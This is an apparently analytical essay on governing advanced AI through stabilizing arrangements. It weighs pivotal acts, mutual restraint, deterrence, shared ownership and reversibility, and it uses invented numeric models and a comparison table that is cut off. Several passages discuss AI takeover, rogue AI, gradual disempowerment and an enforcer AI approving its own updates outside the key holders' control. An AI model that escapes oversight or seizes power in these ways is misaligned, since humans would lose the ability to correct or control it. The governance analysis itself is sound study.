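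Advances in codebreaking do not threaten Shamir's method of splitting a key, because fewer than six shares reveal nothing about the key, however much computing power an attacker has. The founders' signatures are more vulnerable, because anyone who broke a signature scheme that all nine used could forge an order from each of them and so meet the six-vote threshold. The founders could reduce this danger by using several unrelated schemes, so that one discovery would compromise only some of the keys.

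The arrangement would also need a procedure for replacing its signature scheme, and whoever controlled that procedure could cut out the legitimate key holders. Replacing a scheme should therefore require at least as many votes as the most dangerous power it protects. Votes signed with a broken scheme can't be trusted, so the holders would need another way to authorize a replacement. They could install a second, unrelated scheme in advance, or agree to meet in person and confirm one another's new keys. Neither remedy would work for chips that accept orders only under one fixed scheme. Once that scheme was broken, the chips would accept orders from anyone who could forge its signatures, and the only fix would be to replace every chip.

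Even replacing the old cryptography promptly cannot protect information that somebody has already copied. A spy who stole the encrypted weights in 2035 could read them in 2050 if the old encryption had failed by then. The founders could stop the spy from forging orders by changing the signature scheme, but the spy would still have the weights.

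## Spreading protection among many actors

Whoever captures an inspectorate, an enforcer AI or enough of its keys can rule through it. One response is to have many companies, governments and AI systems each protect part of the world and restrain one another, instead of building a single stabilizing arrangement. If one of these actors went wrong, people could replace it without overturning the rest.

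### Critch's case against acting alone

The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes part of the case for this in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He objects to companies that plan a pivotal act of forcibly shutting down every other AGI project by hacking, destroying chips or making threats. He thinks the plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out.

A company with such a plan needs employees who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it, and as it grows, its staff will begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. If the company builds a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves or shut the company down. Competitors will hear of the plan from employees who change jobs. They will fear for their property and even their safety, so they will race harder and take more risks.

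Critch agrees that if the world let other projects continue after someone built safe AGI, one of them would probably cause human extinction. But he denies that the first developer has to stop them itself. Before it had AGI, a company would probably have other surprising capabilities. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted them, and those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. He would even like humanity to have devices that could disable an out-of-control AI's hardware in an emergency, for example with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, but he does not want AGI companies to plan or build them.

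Critch's second argument, in a follow-up essay, is that many institutions could together achieve what others expect from one act. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Some states and companies might design the emitters while others install them. He thinks this would be safer than a single act because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because no group would seem about to seize control. He does not predict that the approach will succeed.

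### What his critics answered

Many of the replies were about whether governments would act. John Wentworth pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. People know why plagues are frightening, and no huge industry profits from this work, yet the world has not banned it. Yudkowsky told Critch to get that ban first, since it should be vastly simpler than what Critch was proposing for AI.

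Wentworth also objected that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the odds of persuading governments. That is fair, but the comparison may not favour acting alone. Another commenter asked what a company would do after melting the world's AI chips. Every government would treat it as an enemy and start rebuilding the factories. To prevent this, the company would need an AI system able to defeat every army, or would have to become the government itself. Acting alone then looks about as hard as persuading governments, and success would create the permanent ruler that people fear.

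Yudkowsky was just as sceptical about the immune system. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had used "burn all GPUs" (the chips that run AI) as his own example to be frank about how frightening such acts are, and he thought vague proposals only sounded gentler.

His questions show that who controls the network afterwards matters more than how many institutions build it. If every country set the rules for its own emitters, each could switch its own off, so the network would be easy to reverse. But any country could also shelter a rogue project. If all the emitters followed one definition of rogue AI, no country could shelter such a project, but whoever wrote the definition would have much of the power of a world government.

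Another critic worried that there would be too little time. He expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of somebody learning to build it, unless someone intervened. He also expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, and every extra participant would slow the careful ones further. Someone who expects this may reasonably accept a desperate gamble, while someone who thinks disaster is only fairly likely has more to lose from one. Much of the disagreement with Critch comes from these different expectations, which arguments about pivotal acts cannot settle.

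### Restraint without a ruler

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney traced a much older form of this dispute. People are insecure under anarchy because nothing restrains their neighbours, and under concentrated rule because nothing restrains the ruler. Deudney calls the alternative "negarchy", an order whose members bind one another so that none can attack or rule the others. His main example is the early United States, where the states gave up the right to make war on one another but kept militias that far outnumbered the small federal army.

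Deudney argues that how much restraint people need depends on how easily they can destroy one another. Distant kingdoms could once live safely without a common authority because their armies took months to meet. Nuclear missiles can cross an ocean in about half an hour, so he thinks anarchy has become unsafe for the whole planet. If AI gives more people the power to destroy one another, his theory implies that they will need tighter mutual restraints, but that a world state would be a dangerous way to supply them.

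His example also shows how mutual restraint can fail. The southern states seceded in 1860 and 1861, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people and left the federal government much stronger. The country survived because no one on either side had the means to destroy it quickly.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (about 2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann also take the US Constitution as a model. They admire its framers for trying to avoid tyranny instead of looking for a perfect ruler. They reason that if people can control the first AGI well enough to give it the right goal, they can also stop it from taking over. People could then give AGI systems to many owners with different aims, and each system would help keep the others in check. Nobody would have to work out what humanity really wants, as the builders of a single benevolent AI would. But people would still have to stop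 every later AGI from taking over.

AGI systems cannot enforce rules on one another if they can break into one another's computers, so the plan depends on secure computing. Peterson and her colleagues find some hope in seL4, the core of an operating system, which has withstood a serious trial attack. It also has a formal proof of security that applies however clever the attacker is, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

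The assumptions may not hold, because a chip could contain a hidden trapdoor. Cost is another obstacle. Peterson and colleagues say that security measures rarely spread if they cost even 3% more, and that trustworthy chips would deliver at most a tenth of the performance per dollar. They also expected software that could find new weaknesses during an attack to arrive before AGI. In 2026, AI models broke into outside organizations' systems, which suggests that such attackers have arrived while most of the world still runs on insecure foundations.

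Secure software would not stop someone from making a plague or a microscopic weapon. The same three authors suggest guarding against those dangers with a network of automatic monitors that watch one another and reveal information to people only when it meets criteria agreed in advance. They cite Thinthread, an American surveillance programme that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The government cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and later adopted a similar system without those protections.

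The proposed network would have "an effective monopoly of force", so it would be a single stabilizing arrangement even though nobody owned it. Someone would still need the right to change its criteria. Every power would also have to switch the network on at the same moment, because whichever finished first might attack the others. Fear of such an attack could lead any of them to strike early. Peterson and her colleagues see "no simple answer" to that problem.

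In one case, people undid a disaster without a central authority. In 2016, hackers took about $60 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as software on the Ethereum network. Most of Ethereum's users moved to a new version of its records in which the theft had not happened, and those who objected kept using the old one. Peterson and her colleagues, who describe the case, call it a terrible precedent because users had expected the code to be final. It is encouraging for anyone who values reversibility, because the majority corrected the mistake and the minority could leave. But the users could reverse the theft only because they still had the earlier records, and deaths in a catastrophe could not be reversed this way.

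### Giving rivals a stake, or a threat

Companies and states might also restrain one another if they owned parts of the same projects. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including the host country's rivals. In his example, any single country could own up to perhaps 20% of the company. The host government could still ban unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalize the company.

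To enforce that promise, Bostrom suggests giving several countries a digital key each and letting the data centres run only while enough of them keep sending signed messages. It would take two-thirds of the countries, acting together, to stop the project. He also hopes that rivals who expect a share of the profits will race less desperately, and that rich and powerful investors will defend the company's independence because their own money is at stake.

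He argues that this would be fairer than a project owned by the United States, which would leave out 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. World share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, while an American project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. The gap is small, and both options are very unequal. The comparison also treats share ownership as influence, though founders with special voting rights can outvote the public, as at Anthropic.

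The plan relies on property law, which is old and well tested. But investors who would resist an unjust seizure would probably also resist a justified shutdown. With wider ownership, more people with influence would lose money if governments ended the project. Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and thinks people may need fundamentally different institutions afterwards. By then, the shareholders might be powerful enough to block that change.

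States that cannot agree on ownership might still deter one another. A rival's superintelligence would threaten them whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so each state has a reason to sabotage any project that comes too close to building one. A state could start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. If every state expected this, none would try for a decisive lead. Advocates call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls a similar regime "Threat of Sabotage" and discusses how to make it more stable, including through agreements.

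Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, but sabotage has to succeed before a rival finishes its project. States must therefore find the project in time and recognize how dangerous it is. If a state can hide a project for six months and needs only four to finish it, the threat of sabotage is useless. Saboteurs must also do enough damage without starting a war. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz finds the proposal interesting and far from crazy if its assumptions hold, but notes that there are several.

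Deterrence requires no world government or permanent inspectorate. But it could last a very long time, because a state that gave up its ability to sabotage others would be at their mercy. It does little to stop small groups, whose projects may be too cheap and well hidden to bomb.

### Elections and markets as a way to correct mistakes

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib think existing institutions can provide much of this protection. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they argue that markets and democratic government are the best way to manage even the far future, including one with advanced AI and settlements in space. They compare writers who fear lock-in to Marx, who correctly saw that industry was concentrating wealth but did not foresee that voters would respond by creating the welfare state.

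Goldstein and Salib argue that democracies can correct mistakes even without wise voters, because people only have to notice that life is getting worse and vote the government out. The losers accept the result because they may win next time, so every policy is provisional. Democracies can also change their own rules, including their voting systems. Goldstein and Salib think these features will matter more in the future, when policies will be harder to judge in advance and a dictator might live for centuries.

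Goldstein and Salib criticize *AGI and Lock-in* for overlooking politics. Its strongest claims concern a dominant institution, but no such institution has ever existed, and elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent one. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that most of the world's powers might agree to create one, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that groups with different values would give up their independence when they could make shorter and weaker agreements.

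This argument is a good reason to study how a dominant institution might arise instead of assuming that it will. It is less reassuring about an emergency, when governments that believed AI was about to kill everyone might accept powers they would otherwise refuse. It also applies mainly to AGI built in democracies. That no institution has become dominant in the past is weak evidence that none will, because earlier rulers did not have AI soldiers and inspectors.

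Liberal institutions would also need some permanent rules. If AI systems could vote and people could copy them cheaply, whoever bought the most computing power could buy an election. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the AI systems' total share of the vote, limiting how fast they reproduce, or requiring random variation in the views of new ones. They expect that many such rules would have to go into a constitution, where ordinary majorities couldn't change them. This is MacAskill's lock-in paradox on a smaller scale. A cap that sensibly protects people in 2050 might be unjust in 2150 if the AI systems have interests of their own, and those with the most votes would have the least reason to lift it.

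### When one failure is enough

The main argument for a single arrangement is that advanced AI may make attack so much easier than defence that nobody would survive a first failure to correct it, even by voting out a bad government.

Yudkowsky argues that one careful developer does not protect the world from the others. In his example, a careful company builds safe AGI and uses it only for harmless things, such as improving public debate. A careless company destroys the world six months later, or, if someone stops that company, an open-source group does it a year later. Protection therefore has to cover everybody, and he thinks any AI system powerful enough to provide it would itself be dangerous. Other writers treat each independent AI project as another draw from Bostrom's urn of inventions, where one black ball may be enough to cause a catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* states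 MIRI's standard that nobody should build AI that could cause extinction unless they have justified confidence in a good outcome. In a decentralized world, every developer would have to meet that standard.

An example with invented numbers shows what the defenders would have to achieve. Suppose each AGI project has a 1% chance per year of producing a system that will cause a global catastrophe unless someone stops it. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years.

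| Number of projects | Nobody stops any failures | Others stop 90% | Others stop 99% | Others stop 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 87% | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | Practically certain | 86% | 18% | 2% |

If each AGI project has a 1% risk of catastrophic failure a year, a single project that nobody can stop is as dangerous as ten projects when others stop 90% of the failures, or a hundred when they stop 99%. Spreading AGI more widely reduces the risk only if the share of failures that nobody stops falls faster than the number of projects grows. Racing makes this harder because, as Bostrom notes, a leading developer has less room to pause for safety work when others are close behind. If racing doubled each project's risk to 2% a year, others would have to stop 95% of the failures among ten projects to match the risk from a single project at 1%.

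The table leaves out the danger that the single project's owner will become a tyrant, which rivals would help prevent. It also assumes that projects fail independently, although AI systems with similar designs could fail together and leave nobody to defend the rest.

Defenders of decentralization deny that attack will always have such an advantage. A commenter on Critch's essay suggested that the first safe AGI could make vaccines against new viruses, threaten to shut down any AI system that attacked people, and help rivals reach compromises. If the AGI's owners also grew richer and stronger than everyone else, they could defend themselves even where attack took somewhat fewer resources than defense. The commenter conceded that less cautious projects might overtake a careful leader.

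Whether the defender has the advantage probably depends on the kind of attack. Critics of decentralized defence generally accept that encryption favours the defender, and seL4 suggests that some software can too. Human bodies are harder to protect. If an engineered disease could spread around the world in 60 days and people needed 100 days to make and distribute a vaccine, being much wealthier than the attacker would not help the defenders unless it closed that gap. Better air filters and protective suits might help, but people would need to have them before the attack.

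Goldstein and Salib suggest that if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, cheap weapons may give governments more reason to fear their citizens and therefore to treat them better. But weapons that help citizens resist tyranny could also let a few of them destroy civilization, so the world would need much stricter policing to survive.

### Competition as a trap

A decentralized order can end without a vote, since each member can change its own behaviour, but a member acting alone may be unable to change the situation they are all in. Every company in a race might prefer that all of them slow down, and still refuse to slow down alone. They have no treaty to repeal and no key holder to persuade. Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in covers such cases.

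MacAskill fears that whichever country or company reaches resources in space first will keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that first owners seldom stay on top. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once dominated their industries, but trade, new inventions and, in Standard Oil's case, the American government ended that. They would rather hand out property rights in space and let people trade. However, the American government was able to break up Standard Oil because it could enforce its orders, and settlers around a distant star might be beyond anyone's reach.

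Competition could also make people powerless on Earth. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that once AI does most of the work, governments will depend on taxes from AI profits and have little reason to represent citizens whose labour they no longer need. Businesses may come to serve AI systems instead of people.

Goldstein and Salib answer that hungry voters would demand a share of the wealth, and that people who received it would remain the economy's main customers. They also reject the comparison with oil states that ignore their citizens. Those governments own the oil and need few people to sell it, whereas citizens who owned AI systems could withhold taxes or stop production. Even if one private company owned all the AI, voters could tax it heavily or take it over.

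This is a strong reply as long as officials still have to obey election results. If AI systems ran the police and the army, a government could ignore both the results and a tax strike. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the AI systems might have goals of their own and bargain with the government for a share of the wealth. That would restrain the government, but it would not necessarily help people.

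Competition between countries could also put those that share more with their citizens at a disadvantage. Suppose two countries start with equal economies run almost entirely by AI, and each could double its output every year by reinvesting all of it. One does this, while the other gives half its output to its citizens and so grows by only 50% a year. After ten years, the first economy is nearly 18 times as large as the second. The second country's citizens might be content with that, since they would still be getting richer and could trade with the first. But keeping their policy would depend on whether their country could defend itself against a rival with a much larger economy.

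## Whether one design can be both secure and reversible

Whether one inspectorate or many rivals protect the world, somebody will eventually propose ending some or all of that protection. The people who decide can err by agreeing when they should refuse (wrongful release) or by refusing when they should agree (wrongful retention).

Nuclear commanders have faced a similar pair of errors for decades. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) described an "always/never dilemma" to a US Senate committee. The president must always be able to use the weapons, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy might be tempted to strike first. But nobody must ever set one off by accident or without authority. Letting junior officers launch on their own would help meet the first requirement but undermine the second. Feaver thinks the right balance changes with technology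 and world politics, so nobody should treat the problem as solved. He also reports that earlier leaders improved the system without making the dilemma worse, so progress on one requirement need not always weaken the other.

### A model with two errors

This model is unpublished and its numbers are invented. Reviewers decide every three years for 60 years whether to end an arrangement. If the danger lasts throughout, each of the 20 reviews has a 1% chance of ending the arrangement by mistake. The chance that at least one review does so is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 2%.

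Suppose instead that the danger had passed before the first review, but the reviewers are so cautious that they wrongly refuse to end the arrangement 90% of the time. The chance that it is still in place after 20 reviews is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

| Reviews in 60 years | Wrongful release, 1% risk at each review | Wrongful release, 0.1% risk at each review | Still stuck, 90% chance of refusal at each review |
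|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (every 15 years) | 4% | 0.4% | 66% |
| 12 (every 5 years) | 11% | 1.2% | 28% |
| 20 (every 3 years) | 18% | 2% | 12% |
| 60 (every year) | 45% | 6% | 0.2% |

Holding more reviews makes wrongful retention less likely and wrongful release more likely. As with expiry clauses, only better judgement reduces both. If the founders want each error below 5% over 20 reviews, a review must end the arrangement at least 13.9% of the time when the danger has gone, and at most 0.26% of the time when it remains. Reviewers can therefore miss most chances to end an arrangement that is no longer needed, but they must almost never end one that still is. The first figure is 54 times the second, while the reviewers in the example achieve a ratio of only ten to one.

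If a second panel judged independently and both had to agree, the chance of a mistaken release at each review would fall from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of a justified release would fall from 10% to 1%. This would improve the ratio to 100 to one, but the chance that a justified release still hasn't happened after 20 reviews would rise to 82%. The second panel is worth adding only if both panels are also more willing to approve a release. If each approved a justified release 60% of the time, both would approve it 36% of the time, and the arrangement would almost certainly end within 20 reviews.

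The model overstates the benefit of frequent reviews because it treats each one as independent of the last. A single mistaken decision is enough for a wrongful release, whereas wrongful retention requires a refusal at every review, and the same people may keep refusing for the same reason. If there is a 10% chance that some key holder with a veto will never agree to anything, the chance that release never happens is at least 10%, however often the reviewers meet.

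### The case that no design can do both

To stop every dangerous project, an arrangement must be able to defeat anyone who tries to end it by force. If it is also reversible, there must be a procedure for shutting it down, such as a vote, a set of keys or a court ruling. An attacker who cannot defeat the arrangement can instead bribe, deceive or threaten the people who carry out the procedure. Designers can make the procedure more demanding, but then honest people will also find it harder to use. And if a wrongful shutdown is final, the attacker has to succeed only once. Even if reviews take place every three years and each has only a 0.1% chance of wrongly shutting the arrangement down, a wrongful shutdown becomes more likely than not after about 2,080 years.

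A wrongful release may be final. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including further progress in training methods and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it, and the largest open models fit into about a terabyte of storage. An owner who deleted every copy of such a model could not prove it to rival states. So if governments lifted a ban for a year and somebody trained a dangerous model, reinstating the ban would not restore the earlier position. They would have to monitor every small cluster able to run the model.

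*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a related conflict in how the United States might guarantee that its AI systems will never help it trample on other countries. For the guarantee to last, each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked it, and other countries could rely on it only to the extent that nobody could change it. But this would mean deliberately suppressing people's ability to change the goals of AI systems, which many researchers think is needed to prevent accidents. The same technique could also preserve malicious principles.

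This argument assumes that a single wrongful release cannot be undone, that the danger lasts indefinitely, and that attackers always have a fixed chance of exploiting the mechanism for reversal. None of these assumptions is certain. If the danger lasts only 60 years, what would go wrong over 2,080 years hardly matters. The error rate might also fall as people gain experience. If it started at 0.1% per review and shrank by a tenth every century, the chance of never having a wrongful release would be about 72%, however long the arrangement lasted.

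Barnett also rates four of his 15 pathways as reversible, including weak enforcement and states' refusal to accept international inspection. A mistaken vote to stop inspections would therefore not become final until somebody trained a dangerous model. That might take months, and governments could change their minds in the meantime. However, Barnett warns that nobody may recognize the point of no return, so he recommends a conservative approach.

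### The case that some designs can

An arrangement can let some people change it without letting everyone change it. Feaver describes permissive action links, devices that make a nuclear weapon inert for anyone who lacks the right code, so that a thief cannot use the weapon but the president still can. Similarly, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, a design could prevent a coup while allowing a repeal. Both require someone or something that can tell the lawful act from the unlawful one.

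Genuine consent can be slow and public and can involve many people, and these features are hard to fake. An attacker who has bribed enough officials can win one vote on one day, but would find it harder to win three public votes held five years apart, with elections in between. If the votes are independent and an attacker has a 1% chance of winning each, the chance of winning all three is one in a million. A justified proposal with a 90% chance at each vote would pass all three 73% of the time. The ratio between these chances is about 730,000 to one, compared with 54 to one in the earlier model. However, even a proposal that everyone supports would be delayed by ten years. Repeated votes also offer little protection against a dictator who stays in power throughout, because seizing power once would be enough to decide all three.

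The parts of an arrangement also don't all need to be equally easy to reverse. If voters dismiss a good chief inspector by mistake, they can reappoint her the following year. Only a mistake about the central prohibition might be final. The founders could therefore let ordinary majorities change the officials, the budget and the methods of inspection, but require the three slow votes to lift the ban. The prohibition could then last while the rest of the arrangement changed, as in the invented plague ban.

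But the parts are not entirely separate. A usurper who controlled the choice of inspectors or methods could end the ban without a vote, by appointing inspectors who ignore violations or by setting methods that fail to detect them. The founders could slow this down, for example by letting voters replace no more than a fifth of the inspectors each year and by running every new method alongside the old one until their results agreed. These limits would also delay honest reformers, though by years rather than centuries.

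A narrow ban also has to remain sufficient as AI takes less computing power to build. At the highest rate Barnett cites, a 60-fold fall each year, MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to shrink to a single chip in about eight months.

Much of the disagreement is about facts: how long the danger will last, how long people will have to notice a mistake, and whether a narrow ban will be enough. A design could probably keep both errors small, though not at zero, if the ban has to last a few decades and covers something that requires an enormous data centre. The case that no design can do this looks much stronger if the ban has to last indefinitely and covers something anyone could do at home.

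### The value of being able to wait

Economists have studied how people should choose when one of their options is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, recounts the best-known example, from a 1974 article by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. The authorities must decide whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging, without yet knowing what either choice is worth. If they preserve the forest now, they can still log it later, but they cannot undo the logging. Arrow and Fisher argued that the authorities should count losing the option to preserve the forest as a cost of logging. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

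Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. Let R be the value of releasing a restriction and K the value of keeping it, both uncertain until the second period. Someone who decides in the first period picks the option with the higher expected value, which is max(E[R], E[K]). Someone who waits to learn both values before choosing has an expected value of E[max(R, K)]. This is never smaller than the first, and the difference is the *option value*, which does not depend on risk aversion.

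Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 if it is safe and −300 if it is not, there is an 80% chance that it is safe, and a permanent ban is worth 0. Building it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, which is better than the ban. If people could first find out whether it is safe, they would build it only if it were, and the expected value would be 80. They should therefore be willing to give up as much as 60 of that value for the chance to wait and find out.

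In Fisher's analysis, waiting gains nothing unless people learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. If nobody can lift a ban, they can't act on what they learn. In the example, such a ban is worth 0, which is less than building superintelligence immediately and taking the risk. So anyone who defends a ban as a way to buy time for research also needs to explain how people would lift it.

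An imperfect exit from the ban can still be worth having. If the reviewers from the earlier model decide when to lift the ban, they will remain stuck with it 12% of the time when superintelligence is safe, and will lift it 18% of the time when superintelligence is not safe. The expected value is then about 59. It rises to about 69 if they cut their rate of mistaken releases to 0.1% per review. Both figures are well above 20, but they leave out the losses from delay. Reviewers who refuse nine justified requests in ten would take 30 years on average to approve one.

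Uncertainty doesn't always justify keeping a restriction in place because, as Sunstein explains, a restriction can cause irreversible harm just as its absence can. Cutting the use of fossil fuels might lead countries to build nuclear power stations, which carry lasting risks of their own, and nobody can recover the money spent on equipment. The OECD also notes that policy costs can be irreversible, and that writers on natural resources often use the example of fishing fleets, which are of little use for anything else. In Sunstein's view, the right choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side.

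A ban on superintelligence does irreversible harm too. People will die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured, and a government that builds a surveillance network to enforce the ban may never dismantle it. Option value favours the choice that is easier to undo, but people still have to work out which choice that is. Sunstein treats reversibility as a matter of degree, asking what it would cost to restore the earlier state rather than just whether anyone could. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but hardly matters, so permanence alone is a poor reason for caution.

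Sometimes people can learn about a technology only by going ahead with it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a firm that learns both by waiting and by expanding the technology's use, when nobody can undo the expansion. Waiting delays the benefits, while expansion might commit everyone to something dangerous. In this model, an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast the technology can grow, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would have no reason to abandon it later.

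For a stabilizing arrangement, this suggests lifting the restrictions in small steps with time between them, so that a mistaken step might do limited harm. But this works only if the early steps give some warning. If some alignment problems appear only once a failure would be unrecoverable, as MIRI's researchers expect, lifting the restrictions slowly would delay the final risk without reducing it much.

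### Whether avoiding catastrophe is enough

The relative weight of the two errors depends on how much the futures in which humanity survives differ in value. Bostrom once proposed a rule of thumb called *Maxipok*, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If all such outcomes are about equally good, people should accept almost any arrangement that makes catastrophe less likely, even a permanent one.

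In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the Maxipok rule with an example called Strong World Government. In the example, small terrorist groups have become able to kill everyone. A world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would permanently make society more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5%. It would therefore lower the future's expected value from 99% to 95% of what it could be, yet following Maxipok would mean choosing it because it reduces the risk of extinction.

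This result depends on the numbers assumed. If the risk of extinction were 10%, the future without the government would be worth only 90%, and the government would be the better choice. Someone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous can therefore accept MacAskill and Assadi's reasoning and still prefer a permanent arrangement to none.

The example also shows how much extra extinction risk would be worth accepting to make the government reversible. Suppose people could dissolve the government once they had good defences against engineered diseases. The 5% loss would then last for only a tiny part of the future, so a removable government would be worth nearly 100%, minus any extra risk of extinction from making it removable. It would be better than the permanent government if the extra risk was below about five percentage points, and better than no government if it was below one.

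MacAskill and Assadi think Maxipok relies on an assumption they call *Dichotomy*, that possible futures are either nearly worthless or very good, with little in between. They consider three arguments for it. First, any reasonably good society might eventually converge on the best way to live. But an immortal dictator might avoid hearing moral arguments, or hear them and not care. Second, there might be a low upper limit on how good a future can be, so that most decent societies would come close to it. But there seems to be no matching limit on how bad things can get, so the bad futures would differ enormously from one another. Third, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any other likely use. They are agnostic about that, but note that groups with different values might divide up space. The future's value would then depend on how much each group controlled, and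 could fall anywhere between the two extremes.

They also think that outcomes other than extinction can have lasting effects. They consider lock-in at least as likely as extinction this century, and think a short period of power could be enough to cause it. A dictator might hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and have AGI before those 20 years ended.

In comments collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that Maxipok is a heuristic, so calling it false is a "type error". He says people should ask how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi attack an unusually strong version of the rule, which forces them to attribute an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy to its supporters. He has more sympathy for the weaker claim that most kinds of lock-in that take humanity away from the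 best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had.

Cotton-Barratt's weaker claim makes permanent arrangements look worse. Suppose a permanent world government has a 10% chance of causing a lock-in of this kind and otherwise does no harm. If the lock-in leaves a tenth of the value, the expected value of the future is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91% of the full value, less than in MacAskill and Assadi's example. A supporter of Maxipok would count that lock-in as an existential catastrophe, and so would share MacAskill and Assadi's reason for wanting a way out. The two sides differ mainly about mild harms. If an arrangement made everyone's life slightly worse forever, MacAskill and Assadi would consider it a great loss, while a strict follower of Maxipok would ignore it.

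Another commenter worried that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures should last. A group that tried to settle this without them would be moving towards a pivotal act. This favours a narrow ban, because it requires less agreement. MacAskill and Assadi suggest, among other things, clauses that would make major treaties lapse unless governments renewed them. Governments could accept such a clause without sharing a vision of the future, though past expiry clauses have a mixed record. But they would still have to agree on who could vote for renewal, and the same differences would probably resurface there.

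### Exits that exist only on paper

A parliament may have the legal right to dismiss its enforcer AI but be unable to manage without it. For example, an inspectorate that starts with 10,000 human inspectors and replaces a tenth of the remaining ones with AI each year will have about 1,200 left after 20 years. If new inspectors need five years of training, dismissing the AI at that point would leave most sites uninspected until the trainees were ready. No responsible parliament would do that, so the arrangement would be entrenched even though the law hadn't changed.

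*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how people lose skills that they delegate to AI. In the model, the loss becomes abrupt once AI passes a critical level of capability, and a society that delegates for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover. This estimate comes from equations rather than observation, and it seems too pessimistic for skills that people could relearn from manuals and recordings. The paper's suggested remedy, which is to keep doing some tasks without AI, is more useful. When AI was highly capable (0.9 on the model's scale), doing a fifth of all tasks without it, or one day's work a week, preserved 92% more skill than the baseline. An inspectorate could apply this by always leaving a fifth of its inspections to people.

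Dependence can also make a restriction harder to impose. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, but the political influence of AI companies as reversible. People who relied on AI for their income or medical care might resist a ban, just as they might later resist switching off the AI that enforced it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that preventing gradual disempowerment requires extra attention to who holds decision rights, how far institutions depend on AI, and whether people can in practice take back what they have delegated. Regulators could satisfy every testing and monitoring rule and still overlook all three.

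People who benefit from the arrangement can also keep it from ending, even when there is a legal way to end it. Founders could cheaply remove part of their motive, for instance by promising inspectors full pensions when the arrangement ends. Compensating a government for losing its veto would be much harder.

Even the people in charge may not know whether an exit still works. Feaver says that reviews of nuclear command found problems with rules and people more often than with equipment. He describes a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to invent work-arounds, which their commanders may not know about or fully understand. Staff at an AI inspectorate might likewise let the enforcer approve its own updates because the official procedure took too long. The key holders might discover this only years later, when they voted to change the enforcer's instructions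 and the vote had no effect.

Regular drills would help to show whether the system could still be reversed. Every few years, the key holders could suspend the enforcer AI in one region for a week and let human inspectors take over, or pass a minor amendment and then repeal it. This would test whether the keys still worked and whether the staff and machines still responded. But a drill would give attackers an opening, so the organizers would have to keep the date secret and leave the other regions fully protected.

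Feaver adds that taking people out of the nuclear launch sequence altogether has long been technically possible, but that every generation of leaders has considered it extremely foolish. Keeping people in important posts at an AI inspectorate would also preserve a staff who knew how to run it without AI.

### The designs side by side

In the table, a usurper is anyone who wants to control or end an arrangement without the right to. The last row combines the narrow ban and slow votes described above with the expiry of all other powers. If nobody makes a decision, most of the arrangements continue or leave the same people in charge.

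| Design | What ends it | Who can end it | What a usurper would need | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage plan (Yudkowsky, Soares) | A handover to a fairer process | The group that carried out the pivotal act | Control of the group or its AI system | The group stays in charge |
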